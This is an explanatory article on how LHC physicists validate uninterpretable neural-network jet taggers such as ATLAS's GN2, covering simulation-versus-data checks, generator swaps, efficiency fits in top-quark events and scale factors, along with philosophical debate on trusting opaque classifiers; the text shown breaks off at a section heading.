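# How particle physicists validate machine-learning classifiers they cannot interpret, and what carries over to AI systems

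## What the classifiers do and what trusting them means

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory in Geneva, smashes protons together up to a billion times a second. Physicists call the recorded outcome of one collision an event. Almost all events come from processes they already understand well. The events they want, such as those in which a Higgs boson appears and promptly decays, are rare and leave much the same debris in the detector as more common processes. Most analyses of LHC data therefore start by separating the *signal*, the process someone is looking for, from the *background*, everything else that resembles it.

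Neural networks now do much of this sorting. *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, by Boge and de Regt, traces particle physicists' first trials of them to the late 1980s. Current networks have millions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, and nobody can translate those numbers into a rule that a person could follow. Physicists still publish measurements with error bars. Whether this is justified depends on what they have to know about a classifier before using it, which is less than one might expect.

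### A tagger for jets

A quark or gluon that flies out of a collision turns almost at once into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. Physicists often need to know what kind of particle started a jet. For example, Higgs bosons often decay into pairs of bottom quarks, so physicists studying them need to distinguish jets started by bottom quarks (b-jets) from those started by charm quarks (c-jets), by tau leptons, and by the light quarks and gluons that start most jets (light-jets). A classifier that does this is called a tagger.

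ATLAS, one of the large LHC experiments, uses a tagger called GN2. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) describes it in detail. GN2 uses the fact that particles containing bottom quarks live for about 1.5 trillionths of a second, long enough at their speeds to travel between a few millimetres and a few centimetres before decaying. Some of the tracks in a b-jet therefore point back to a spot slightly away from the collision. Charm quarks also produce displaced decays, which makes c-jets hard to distinguish from b-jets.

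GN2 takes as input a few properties of the jet as a whole and up to 40 particle tracks. If a jet has more than 40, the software drops the tracks that point most nearly straight back to the collision. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, in which the internal representation of each track takes in information from all the others. With about 2.3 million parameters it is tiny by the standards of language models. It outputs four probabilities, $p_b$, $p_c$, $p_\tau$ and $p_u$, one for each kind of jet (the $u$ stands for light-jets), and ATLAS combines them into a single score:

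$$D_b = \log\frac{p_b}{0.2\,p_c + 0.05\,p_\tau + 0.75\,p_u}$$

ATLAS chose the weights in the denominator, which set how much each type of background counts. A jet with probabilities of 0.70 for bottom, 0.20 for charm, 0.02 for tau and 0.08 for light gets a score of about 1.9.

An analysis needs a yes-or-no answer, so ATLAS sets a threshold on the score, called a working point, and tags every jet above it. The *efficiency* is the fraction of true b-jets that pass, and the *mis-tag rate* is the same fraction for another kind of jet. ATLAS defines five working points for GN2, with efficiencies of 65%, 70%, 77%, 85% and 90%. A looser threshold tags more b-jets but also more jets of other kinds. In simulation, at the commonly used 70% working point, GN2 mis-tags less than a third as many c-jets as its predecessor.

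Besides the four probabilities, GN2 outputs a guess about where each track came from and which pairs of tracks share an origin. The ATLAS Collaboration says these extra outputs make the network more interpretable. They also improve performance, since without them in training the network lets through up to about 1.4 times as many c-jets and light-jets. The extra outputs are good evidence that the network encodes something about displaced decays, but they don't show how it gets from that information to the four probabilities.

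### Training on collisions that never happened

Physicists cannot label real jets by hand, the way people label photographs to train an image classifier, because no expert can look at the tracks and energy deposits in the detector and say for certain which quark began a jet. Labels exist only in simulation, where a program called a generator produces artificial collisions and a second program works out what the detector would have recorded. The simulation keeps a full record of every particle, and a jet is labelled a b-jet if that record includes a particle that contains a bottom quark, exceeds a minimum momentum and lies close to the jet's axis. ATLAS trains four copies of GN2, each on about 260 million of these simulated jets, and ensures that no analysis scores a simulated jet with a copy that trained on it.

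Textbook supervised learning requires labelled examples of the kind of data the classifier will be used on. By that standard, according to the lecture notes *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022), no machine-learning application at the LHC is properly supervised. The simulations are very good, but they have to cover everything from sub-nuclear reactions to a detector the size of a building, and Nachman and Shimmin stress in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics* (2019) that they remain approximations. For example, physicists only partly understand how quarks turn into the particles that make up a jet. The inputs to GN2, and the correlations between them, therefore differ between simulated and real collisions. Machine-learning researchers call this a distribution shift and usually worry about it arising after deployment, but it affects a tagger from the first real jet onwards.

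A shift of this sort can greatly change a classifier's efficiency, the fraction of b-jets it keeps, even within simulation. ATLAS sets its thresholds on simulated pairs of top quarks, where most jets have a momentum below 250 GeV (the unit that particle physicists use for energy and, loosely, for momentum). With the same network, the threshold that keeps 70% of b-jets there keeps only 30% in a second simulated sample, whose jets run from 250 to 6,000 GeV. Efficiency depends on both the classifier and the population of jets, so a figure quoted without the population means very little.

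### Lost sensitivity and wrong answers

When someone proposes a neural network for an analysis, colleagues tend to ask about the uncertainty on the network. Nachman (2019) argues in *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches* that this question conflates two largely unrelated things. A small made-up analysis shows the difference.

Suppose theory predicts that the data contain $S = 100$ signal events and $B = 200$ background events. A cut on a classifier's score keeps a fraction $\varepsilon_S = 60\%$ of the signal and $\varepsilon_B = 10\%$ of the background, so the analysts expect 60 + 20 = 80 events to pass. They want the signal strength $\mu$, the amount of signal in the data relative to the prediction. A value of 1 means that the theory has it right, and 0 means no signal at all. If $N$ events pass, their estimate is

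$$\hat\mu = \frac{N - \varepsilon_B B}{\varepsilon_S S}$$

With 80 events this gives (80 − 20)/60 = 1. But suppose the true mis-tag rate is 15% and nobody knows it. Then 30 background events pass, the total is 90, and the formula gives (90 − 20)/60 = 1.17. The analysts report 17% more signal than there is, and the excess is all background.

A second team's classifier also keeps 15% of the background, but this team knows it. They subtract 30 instead of 20 and get (90 − 30)/60 = 1, the right answer. Having a worse classifier only makes their measurement slightly less precise. A count of $N$ events fluctuates by about $\sqrt{N}$, so the statistical error on $\mu$ grows from $\sqrt{80}/60 \approx 0.15$ to $\sqrt{90}/60 \approx 0.16$.

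With a hundred times as much data, the team with the worse classifier would report 1.00 ± 0.016, while the team with the wrong mis-tag rate would report 1.17 ± 0.016, more than ten standard errors from the true value. When the signal is rarer, a smaller error in the mis-tag rate produces the same bias. If there are 100 signal events among 100,000 background events, and the analysts believe their mis-tag rate is 0.10% when it is 0.11%, they would again get 1.17.

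So physicists concentrate on the numbers that enter the formula. They correct simulated efficiencies with scale factors measured in real data, estimate the amount of background using control regions that contain little signal, and include the remaining uncertainty in the final error bar through nuisance parameters. None of these steps requires knowing why the network gives a particular jet a particular score. Nachman writes that, as far as bias goes, a trained network is a fixed function of its inputs, much like the mass of a jet, which is also a complicated non-linear function of many measurements. Physicists ask how well the simulation predicts the distribution of jet mass, without assigning an uncertainty to its definition.

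What makes one classifier better than another, then? Let $x$ stand for everything the detector measures about an event, and define the likelihood ratio

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{p(x\mid\text{signal})}{p(x\mid\text{background})}$$

which is how much more often signal looks like $x$ than background does. By a theorem of the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, among all selections that admit a given fraction of the background, the one that keeps the most signal accepts the events whose $\lambda$ exceeds some threshold. It is like shopping on a fixed budget. Every region of $x$ buys some signal at a price in background, and the sensible shopper takes the best bargains first and stops when the money runs out.

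Nobody can write down $\lambda$ for a jet with 40 tracks. But a flexible enough network, given enough examples and the standard training objective, approaches

$$f(x) = \frac{\lambda(x)}{\lambda(x) + N_B/N_S}$$

where $N_B$ and $N_S$ are the numbers of background and signal examples in training. This $f$ goes up whenever $\lambda$ goes up, so a cut on the network's output amounts to a cut on the likelihood ratio, which is the best cut available. If the network is too small, or the training too short, or the training simulation inaccurate, the output ranks events in a somewhat wrong order and the selection admits more background than it needed to.

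A weaker classifier can require much more data. When the signal is small compared with the background, a cut multiplies the expected significance of a discovery by $\varepsilon_S/\sqrt{\varepsilon_B}$. In a simulated jet problem, Nachman and Shimmin found that this factor peaked at about 2.5 for a network that took in the individual particles of each jet, and at about 1.5 for one that used four summary quantities. Since significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, physicists using the weaker network would need nearly three times as many collisions to reach the same expected significance. Their answer would still be unbiased, provided they knew the network's efficiencies.

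This distinction also explains why ATLAS can train GN2 partly on the decays of a Z′, a heavy particle that may not exist. These decays supply plenty of high-momentum jets. In Nachman's scheme, a mismatch between the training sample and reality makes the analysis less sensitive but doesn't bias it. Bias arises when the sample that analysts use to predict how many events will pass doesn't match reality. The two mismatches are easy to confuse because analysts often use the same simulation for both training and prediction.

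Some analyses are an exception because they skip the threshold, treat the network's output as the likelihood ratio itself, and use standard large-sample formulas to calculate the significance. An imperfect network then produces wrong significances. Physicists can correct this by simulating the experiment many times to see how the statistic behaves, which again replaces an assumption about the network with a measurement of its output. This correction depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

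### Reliability without understanding

All of this assumes that people can know the error rates of a function they do not understand. Philosophers of science disagree about whether they can.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation without checking every step. A large simulation has far more steps than any person could check. If justified belief required checking them, almost nobody would be justified in believing anything a computer produced, and much of modern science would be unjustified too. Durán and Formanek draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky one from a bad machine, makes it more likely that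 tomorrow's cup will be good too, and the drinker can benefit from this without looking inside the machine. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. It is stricter than Goldman's because scientists must also have reasons to think the process is reliable. These reasons can come from four sources: checks of the code and of its results against the world, agreement among differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

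Reliabilists themselves say that a high test score is not enough to justify believing a classifier. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), which extends reliabilism to machine learning, discusses a 2016 network that sorted identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect. When its makers retrained it on shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not merely memorised its examples. Durán still argues that no one could justifiably believe its classifications, because no one has any reason to think that faces reveal criminality.

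*Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede 2022) makes the best case on the other side. A test set normally comes from the same source as the training set. Networks that do equally well on it can behave very differently in use, and in many domains unusual cases are too common for any test set to cover. Someone who understood the network could predict where it would fail, but its past success alone doesn't show this. Duede anticipates the reply that people have always relied on instruments they did not understand. Galileo had no adequate theory of lenses, but a stable physical process connected his telescope to what it was pointed at, and once observers had found the limits of that process, they could trust it within them. A network instead connects input to output through a learned procedure whose principles nobody knows. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying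 on networks, and denies only that any familiar kind of justification, including a good track record, explains how.

Boge and de Regt also worry that a network may depend on features for which people have no concept. They cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2018), who reweighted simulated collisions so that the distribution of one quantity, the mass of a hypothetical new particle, became flat. A network that had distinguished signal from background very well began to fail, although nobody had programmed it to use mass. The physicists could run this test because they already had the concept of mass, and they would not have known what to flatten if the network had relied on a feature they had no concept of.

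Duede's argument is strongest against trust based on a test set that resembles the training set. Physicists agree that such a test is not enough, so they measure GN2's error rates again in real collisions instead of relying on the simulated ones. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that opacity is a problem when scientists treat a network's output as a finding in its own right. Physicists don't use a tagger that way, since no one publishes the claim that a particular jet came from a bottom quark. Their published claims depend on how often the tagger is right across many thousands of jets, and they can measure that rate without understanding how the tagger works.

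The objection still applies wherever physicists cannot make that measurement. An efficiency measured in one population of jets may not hold in another, as the fall from 70% to 30% illustrates, and the physicists Nachman and Shimmin warn that validating a deep network's response across all its inputs is generally not feasible. For a tagger, the philosophical question thus becomes largely an experimental one about how well a measured error rate applies to jets other than those used to measure it.

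## Comparing simulated with real collisions

A tagger trained on simulated jets performs as predicted on real jets only if the simulation accurately reproduces the jet properties the tagger relies on. Physicists don't know exactly which properties those are, so they compare simulated with real collisions wherever they can, starting with the network's inputs.

### One input at a time

The simplest check is a histogram of one input, with real events and the simulated prediction overlaid and their ratio in a narrow panel underneath. This made-up example has 2,000 real jets and 8,000 simulated ones, so each simulated jet counts as a quarter of a jet to make the totals agree.

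| Bin | Data | Simulation | Data / simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 440 | 0.91 ± 0.05 |
| 2 | 900 | 900 | 1.00 ± 0.03 |
| 3 | 500 | 480 | 1.04 ± 0.05 |
| 4 | 200 | 180 | 1.11 ± 0.08 |

If the simulation were perfect, the ratios would scatter around 1, with about two-thirds of them within one error bar of 1. Here they rise from left to right, which suggests that real jets have slightly higher values than simulated ones. Some physicists divide simulation by data instead, which reverses the slope.

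To judge whether the difference could be chance, physicists compute a chi-squared. One version appears in *Calibration of electromagnetic shower features in the CMS calorimeter with machine-learning techniques* (2026), by the CMS Collaboration, which runs the LHC's other large general-purpose experiment:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\text{bins}} \frac{(D-S)^2}{\delta_D^2+\delta_S^2}$$

Here $D$ and $S$ are the real and simulated counts in a bin, and $\delta_D$ and $\delta_S$ are their statistical errors. For real jets, $\delta_D^2$ equals the count. For simulated jets, $\delta_S^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, which in this example is a quarter of the count. The first bin contributes 40²/(400 + 110) ≈ 3.1, and the others contribute 0, 0.6 and 1.6. CMS divides the total, 5.4, by one less than the number of bins, giving 1.8. Even with a perfect simulation, chance would produce a value at least this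 large about one time in seven, so this mismatch is not yet a concern.

With ten times as many real and simulated jets in the same proportions, the ratios would stay the same but chi-squared would be 54, a value that would essentially never occur by chance. So chi-squared measures how strong the evidence for a discrepancy is, and the ratio panel shows how big the discrepancy is. Chi-squared also ignores the order of the bins, so it does not reflect the steady slope that a person sees at once.

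Simulated collisions often differ from real ones by a large amount. *Physics Objects in CMS Run 3* (Seidel, 2026) reports that CMS had to increase the spread of its simulated jet energy measurements by 10 ± 4% to match data from 2016–2018. Simulated electron showers differ from real ones because of electronic noise, dead regions of the detector, radiation damage and imperfect knowledge of how much material is in front of the calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures energy. The ATLAS Collaboration considers it impractical to correct every wrong input to GN2 separately, so it corrects the tagger's efficiencies instead.

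Analysts also want to check the inputs without looking at the events where a signal would show up. In *Search for flavour-changing neutral-current couplings between the top quark and the Higgs* (2024), ATLAS physicists used only events that scored below 0.5 on their network, which kept the signal under 10% of the sample. After a fit adjusted the background prediction, they found no discrepancies in any input. This result is more reassuring about background-like events than about the high-scoring events that matter most to the search.

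### Correlations and the two-sample test

A simulation can match the data in every single-input histogram and still badly misestimate the network's efficiency. Suppose a classifier has two yes-or-no inputs, and each is "yes" half the time in both simulation and data. In simulation the inputs are independent, so both are "yes" in 25% of events. In data they always match, so both are "yes" in 50%. A classifier that accepts only events with two "yes" inputs is therefore twice as efficient in data as in simulation.

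Physicists therefore look at pairs of inputs too. For *Measurements of Higgs boson production* (2022), a study of Higgs bosons decaying to tau leptons, the CMS Collaboration tested the 14 inputs of each network and all 91 pairs of them before applying the networks to data. Prediction and data generally agreed within 5–10%, well inside the typical uncertainty of 10–15%. The simulation was still imperfect, but the uncertainty was large enough to cover its errors. Testing the pairs mattered because CMS found that the networks depended especially on correlations among three mass variables.

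Checking inputs in pairs isn't always enough either, because three inputs can look independent in every pair even though any two of them determine the third. GN2 takes in up to 40 tracks, each described by several numbers, so nobody could inspect all the combinations.

In a classifier two-sample test, physicists label events as real or simulated and train a second network to tell them apart. If the two samples follow the same distribution, no network can do better than guessing. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real event scores higher than a randomly chosen simulated one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

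Two finite samples rarely give an AUC of exactly 0.5, even when they come from the same distribution, so physicists need to know how far chance can move it. *Proton Structure from Neural Simulation-Based Inference at the LHC* (2026) describes a test on two simulated samples that differed in one uncertain setting. A classifier could tell the samples apart until the physicists reweighted one to match the other, which moved the AUC to 0.5. They also shuffled the labels and repeated the test 1,000 times to get the spread of AUCs expected when the samples don't differ.

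The reweighting uses a classifier as well. Just as a network trained on signal and background approximates their likelihood ratio, one trained on real and simulated events approximates the ratio for those two, a property that the physicists behind *Know What You Don't Flow* (2026) use to reweight generated events. If the training sample has equal numbers of each, an event to which the classifier gives a probability $c$ of being real gets the weight

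$$w = \frac{c}{1-c}$$

which estimates how many times as common such events are in data as in simulation.

In the yes-or-no example, events with two "yes" inputs are twice as common in data as in simulation, so an ideal classifier outputs 2/3 for them and their weight is 2. Events whose inputs disagree never occur in data, so they get weight 0. The weighted simulation matches the data, but half of the simulated events no longer contribute.

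Physicists can test such weights by using a second generator's output in place of real data. *Explicit or Implicit?* (2026) did this with two generators of electron–proton collisions, treating Djangoh's output as data and Rapgap's as simulation. The weights brought Rapgap's distributions much closer to Djangoh's in all four quantities compared.

In *Calibration of electromagnetic shower features*, CMS applied the method to about 10 million real and 19 million simulated showers from electrons. The physicists wanted to correct the simulated showers without also correcting the electrons' momenta, because other analyses would use electrons and photons with different momenta. So they first reweighted the simulation to match the data in momentum, direction and surrounding activity, and then trained a classifier on the shower shapes as well.

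A cooling problem in September 2022 switched off about 7% of the channels in one end of the calorimeter. The edges of the resulting hole differed slightly between data and simulation, which made the weights spike there. Two other inputs differed so much between data and simulation that correcting them would have required very uneven weights, wasting much of the simulated sample. The CMS team left them uncorrected, which was tolerable only because these inputs had little influence on the classifier. The team also warns that the correction strictly holds only for the generator and settings used to derive it.

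With enough events, a two-sample test will detect differences between simulated and real collisions that are too small to matter or that the original tagger ignores. A weak second network can also miss a difference that matters. Analysts need to know whether the mismatch changes the tagger's output, and they can check that directly.

### The output in samples of known composition

If a histogram of tagger scores differs between simulation and data, either the tagger behaves differently on real jets or the sample contains a different mix of jets. Physicists reduce this ambiguity by choosing events whose composition they know from other evidence.

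Physicists often use pairs of top quarks for this comparison, because a top quark almost always decays to a bottom quark. In *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026), the CMS Collaboration tested taggers that help decide, during data-taking, which collisions to keep. It selected events with an electron, a muon of opposite charge and at least two jets, and more than 95% of these events contained top-quark pairs. The distribution of scores agreed well with simulation, and for most jets the efficiencies were within a few percent of the simulated values. The agreement was worst for jets below 50 GeV and for jets that a slower, more accurate version of the tagger had scored low.

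Radiation damage and hardware failures change the detector over time, so CMS also split the 2024 data into four periods, and saw no significant trend. For most of these comparisons, the physicists required a loose minimum score from the slower tagger to remove other jets. This weakens the test, because real b-jets that both versions miss for the same reason could drop out of the sample before anyone counted them.

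The mix of jet types is uncertain even in top-quark events. *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in tt̄ events* (2026), an ATLAS study of the tagger GN2, found that simulation predicted the wrong number of light-jets in one of its selections. The physicists let that number vary in their fit so that they wouldn't mistake the simulation's error for the tagger's.

### Checking GN2's side outputs

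Physicists can also check GN2's predictions of where tracks came from, because they know the true origins in simulation. GN2 correctly labels 84% of the tracks that came from the decay of a particle containing a bottom quark, including tracks from any charm particle produced in that decay, and 84% of the tracks it gives that label are labeled correctly.

GN2 also predicts which tracks emerged from the same point, called a vertex. The masses physicists calculate from these groups of tracks agree well with the true masses, although nobody trained the network to predict mass. This is better evidence that GN2 has learned real physics than a high tagging score would be, because a network could score well by exploiting a quirk of the simulation.

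This reveals less about the main decision than one would hope. GN2 has a shared transformer followed by three small networks, one for each task. The network that classifies the jet receives a single summary of the whole jet, but not the track labels or the vertices. GN2 can therefore label every track correctly and still misclassify the jet, or the other way round.

Training without the side tasks lowers GN2's background rejection, the reciprocal of its mis-tag rate, by up to 30%. Restoring one of them recovers most of the loss, so they seem to provide much the same information. The side tasks evidently improve the shared part of the network, but that improvement doesn't establish that any particular decision depends on a displaced vertex. An analyst could at least be suspicious of a jet that has a high b-score but no track labelled as coming from a bottom-quark decay. ATLAS leaves direct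 use of the side tasks' outputs in analyses to future work.

### Swapping the generator

Physicists also test how much a tagger's efficiency depends on the choice of simulation. They keep the network and its threshold fixed, produce new events with a different generator, pass them through the detector simulation, and measure the fraction of each kind of jet that the tagger accepts. They then divide this new efficiency by the original one. The ratio would be 1 if the choice of generator made no difference.

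ATLAS trained GN2 on events in which the program Pythia turned quarks and gluons into jets. It then replaced Pythia with Herwig and, separately, replaced the whole generator with Sherpa. It did the same for DL1d, GN2's simpler predecessor, which takes 44 inputs, including outputs of other algorithms.

| Rival generator | Jets | DL1d, 70% working point | GN2, 70% | DL1d, 85% | GN2, 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
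| Herwig | b | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Herwig | c | 0.951 | 0.904 | 0.977 | 0.983 |
| Herwig | light | 1.003 | 1.000 | 1.015 | 1.011 |
| Sherpa | b | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Sherpa | c | 0.923 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.931 |
| Sherpa | light | 1.039 | 1.013 | 1.077 | 1.042 |

Changing the generator changes GN2's efficiencies by 1–2% for b-jets, up to about 10% for c-jets and at most about 4% for light-jets. The ATLAS Collaboration concludes that GN2 depends no more on the generator than DL1d does, although it is much more complex. The table mostly supports this, and for light-jets GN2 varies less than DL1d. The exception is c-jets with Herwig at the 70% working point, where GN2's mis-tag rate falls by 9.6% and DL1d's by 4.9%.

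Swapping generators measures how much they disagree, but the true value may lie outside their range. At these working points, both alternative generators give GN2 a lower c-jet mis-tag rate than Pythia does. But *Simultaneous efficiency measurements* reports that in real collisions, for jets above GN2's strictest threshold, the rate is between 1.07 and 1.74 times the Pythia value, depending on momentum. The uncertainties are 12–32%, so none of the four measurements is conclusive alone, but all of them are above the Pythia value, while the alternative generators' rates are below it. Changing the generator also doesn't test the detector simulation. Physicists still use the differences between generators, usually as nuisance parameters in the final fit.

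### A large shift between two simulations

Swapping generators changes the jets only modestly. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Top Taggers from JetClass to a Full-Simulation Z' → tt̄ Search*, Kumari and Sarkar (2026) measured the effect of changing much more at once. They trained seven taggers to recognise jets containing the decay products of a top quark. The training jets came from JetClass, a public dataset made with a fast, approximate detector simulation. The dataset contains no pileup, the debris of other proton collisions at almost the same moment, and its jets have momenta between 500 and 1,000 GeV.

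They then applied the taggers, without retraining them, to a simulated search for a Z′ decaying to top quarks. This time the simulation modelled the full CMS detector, included realistic pileup, and covered momenta from 400 to 1,600 GeV. The table gives each tagger's AUC, now for separating top jets from background. The search values are averages over six possible Z′ masses.

| Tagger | JetClass | Z′ search |
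|---|---|---|
| UParT (transformer) | 0.996 | 0.911 |
| ParT (transformer) | 0.994 | 0.927 |
| GloParT (transformer) | 0.993 | 0.928 |
| ParticleNet (graph network) | 0.982 | 0.897 |
| Two image networks | 0.981 and 0.980 | 0.896 each |
| Boosted decision tree | 0.972 | 0.887 |

Every tagger's AUC fell by between 0.065 and 0.085. One minus the AUC is the chance of ranking a background jet above a top jet. This chance rose about 22-fold for UParT, from 0.4% to 8.9%, and from 2.8% to 11.3% for the decision tree. The three transformers still ranked highest and the decision tree lowest, but UParT fell from first place to third. That fall is weak evidence that UParT is worse than the other two, because some of the transformers also swapped places when Kumari and Sarkar retrained them from different random starting points.

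Much of the loss came from how the jets were selected and had little to do with the detector. JetClass includes a top jet only if all the top quark's decay products landed inside the jet, whereas the search had no such requirement. For the lightest Z′, only 44% of the signal jets would have met it. Restricting the test to those jets brought the AUCs at that mass back up to between 0.953 and 0.988. Pileup made only a modest difference. The study can't fully separate the remaining causes, partly because the image networks and the decision tree also received fewer particles per jet than in training.

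The AUC also hides differences that matter to a search, which has to reject nearly all of the background. Among jets of similar momentum, with 1% of the background let through, ParT kept 37–47% of the top jets and the smaller image network kept 12–21%. The best transformer's expected significance was 1.3 times the decision tree's when both rejected 90% of the background, and 3.3 times when both rejected 99.9%. Kumari and Sarkar could measure all of this because they knew which process had produced each jet, which nobody knows for jets in real collisions.

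## Measuring a classifier's error rates in real data

Physicists need to know what fraction of real b-jets pass a given threshold. Comparing simulated with real collisions can show that the simulation is wrong somewhere, but it doesn't give them this fraction. They can't label individual real jets, so they select events in which something other than the tagger, such as an electron and a muon produced alongside the jets, indicates what most of the jets are. They then count how many of those jets the tagger accepts.

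### Two b-jets in one event

Suppose physicists have 1,000 events and know that each contains two b-jets. The tagger accepts both jets in 490 events, one jet in 420 and neither in 90. It has accepted 2 × 490 + 420 = 1,400 of the 2,000 b-jets, so its efficiency is 70%.

In practice they seldom know the total, because events without any b-jets also end up among those with no tags. Fortunately, they can do without it. If the tagger accepts each b-jet with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever happens to the other one, $N$ events should give $N_2 = N\varepsilon^2$ double tags and $N_1 = 2N\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ single tags. The unknown $N$ then cancels:

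$$\frac{2N_2}{2N_2+N_1} = \frac{2N\varepsilon^2}{2N\varepsilon} = \varepsilon$$

With the numbers above, this is 980/1,400 = 0.70, since 980 of the 1,400 tagged jets have a tagged partner. One tag shows that the event is of the right kind, so the partner is a fair test of the tagger.

This works only if the two jets are independent. Suppose the efficiency is 80% in half of the events and 60% in the other half, perhaps because their jets have different momenta. The average is still 70%, but now there are 500 double tags and 400 single tags, and the formula gives 1,000/1,400, or about 71%. Physicists reduce this bias by measuring the efficiency separately for jets of different momentum.

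Contamination distorts the efficiency estimate more. If the sample also contains 200 events with one b-jet and one light-jet, and the tagger never accepts the light-jet, these events add 140 single tags and the formula gives 980/1,540 = 0.64 instead of the true 0.70. Real samples contain far more contamination than this, so physicists have to measure it along with the efficiency.

### ATLAS's measurement of GN2

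In *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (2026), the ATLAS Collaboration measured GN2's efficiency in collisions from 2022 and 2023. They selected events with exactly one electron, one muon of opposite charge and two jets. Most of these events come from a pair of top quarks. Each top quark decays to a bottom quark and a W boson, and one W boson produces the electron while the other produces the muon. Requiring one electron and one muon removes most events in which a Z boson decays to two electrons or two muons. The selection doesn't use GN2's score, so it doesn't favour b-jets that are easy for GN2 to identify.

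Even so, the two jets are often not both b-jets. One of them may come from a gluon that a quark radiated, for example, while a real b-jet has too little momentum to count. To estimate how often this happens, the physicists paired each jet with one of the two leptons (the electron and the muon), choosing the pairing that gave the smaller sum of squared masses. A jet and a lepton from the same top quark have a combined mass of at most about 150 GeV, whereas an unrelated jet and lepton can exceed that. The team therefore divided the events at 175 GeV:

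| Higher-momentum jet with its lepton | Lower-momentum jet with its lepton | Role |
|---|---|---|
| below 175 GeV | below 175 GeV | main region, richest in events with two b-jets |
| below 175 GeV | 175 GeV or more | control region for events where only the higher-momentum jet is a b-jet |
| 175 GeV or more | below 175 GeV | control region for events where only the lower-momentum jet is a b-jet |
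| 175 GeV or more | 175 GeV or more | control region for events with no b-jets |

Only about 58% of events in the main region have two true b-jets, according to the simulation. The fraction exceeds 80% when both jets have high momentum and is much lower when both have low momentum.

The physicists then sorted the jets into four momentum ranges between 20 and 400 GeV, which gives ten combinations for a pair. In the main region they also sorted each jet into one of six score ranges, separated by GN2's five working points. That makes 36 combinations of scores for each combination of momenta, or 360 bins. The three control regions add ten bins each, without any division by score, for a total of 390. In a main-region bin where the higher-momentum jet is in score range $k$ and the other in score range $m$, the expected number of events is

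$$\begin{aligned}\nu_{km} ={}& c_{bb}\,n_{bb}\,P_b(k)\,P_b(m) + c_{bl}\,n_{bl}\,P_b(k)\,P_l(m) \\ &+ c_{lb}\,n_{lb}\,P_l(k)\,P_b(m) + c_{ll}\,n_{ll}\,P_l(k)\,P_l(m)\end{aligned}$$

Here $n_{bb}$ is the simulated number of events with two b-jets, $n_{bl}$ is the number in which only the higher-momentum jet is a b-jet, and so on. The letter $l$ stands for any jet that isn't a b-jet. Each $c$ is a factor by which the fit may scale a simulated number. $P_b(k)$ is the probability that a b-jet's score falls in range $k$, and $P_l(k)$ is the same probability for other jets. The first term extends the double-tag argument from two outcomes per jet to six. It also relies on the independence assumption, since it multiplies the two jets' probabilities.

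A maximum-likelihood fit finds the values of 60 parameters that make the 390 observed counts most probable. Forty are composition factors, four for each of the ten momentum combinations. The other 20 are efficiencies, five for each of four momentum ranges. Only five are free in each momentum range because a jet must fall into one of six score ranges, so the six probabilities sum to one. $P_l$ comes from simulation, corrected by a separate measurement of light jets, rather than from the fit.

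The composition factors ranged from about 0.7 to 1.3. For events with two b-jets, all ten were below 1, from 0.78 to 0.93. Letting the factors vary kept the composition error from affecting the efficiency.

To check the method, the physicists ran the fit on simulated events treated as data, including samples with altered jet composition, and found negligible bias. This is good evidence that the fit works even when the assumed jet composition is wrong, but weaker evidence for independence, because the check would not reveal a link between the two jets that exists in real collisions but not in simulated ones.

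To estimate the systematic uncertainties, the physicists changed one feature of the simulation at a time, repeated the fit and took the shift in the efficiency as the uncertainty. The simulation greatly underestimated one of these features, the number of electrons that come from decays inside jets and not from a W or Z boson. The team checked this number using events where the electron and muon have the same charge, which top-quark pairs rarely produce. The 2022 data contained up to 5.5 times as many of these electrons as the simulation, and the 2023 data up to 3.4 times as many. Since these electrons make up only a few thousandths of the main sample, the effect on the efficiency was 1–7% for jets below 40 GeV and generally unimportant above that.

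The total uncertainty ranges from about 1% to 25%. It is smallest for jets of 60–140 GeV that pass the strictest threshold, where there are plenty of b-jets and little else. It is largest for jets of 20–40 GeV that fail the loosest threshold, because few b-jets score that low, most jets there are of other kinds, and small errors in the simulated jet energies have a large effect.

### What simulation alone would have got wrong

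Dividing each measured probability by the simulated one gives a scale factor:

$$\text{SF} = \frac{P_b^{\text{data}}}{P_b^{\text{sim}}}$$

GN2's scale factors for b-jets lie between 0.9 and 1.3, though some of the uncertainties are so large that some departures from 1 may not be real. ATLAS analysts apply the factors as weights, so a simulated b-jet that passes the threshold and has a scale factor of 0.95 counts as 0.95 of a jet. They also weight the jets that fail, to keep the total the same. If the simulated efficiency is 70% and the scale factor is 0.95, the true efficiency is 66.5%, and each failing jet must count as 33.5/30 ≈ 1.12 jets.

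Small errors in the efficiency compound when an analysis requires several tags. If real b-jets pass 5% less often than simulated ones, an analysis that requires four tagged b-jets will keep about 81% (0.95⁴) of the expected signal. Without the correction, the analysts would underestimate the signal by about 19%.

The errors for light-jets are much larger. In most score ranges GN2's light-jet scale factors are between 1.3 and 1.5, so real light-jets pass considerably more often than simulated ones. The factor is compatible with 1 only among jets that fail the loosest threshold. In the earlier made-up analysis with 100 signal and 200 background events, the analysts believed that 60% of the signal and 10% of the background would pass. With a scale factor of 1.4, 14% of the background passes, which is 28 events instead of 20. The analysts count 88 events, subtract the 20 background events they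 expected, and report a signal strength of 68/60 = 1.13, which is 13% too high because they counted 8 background events as signal.

### Charm and light-jets

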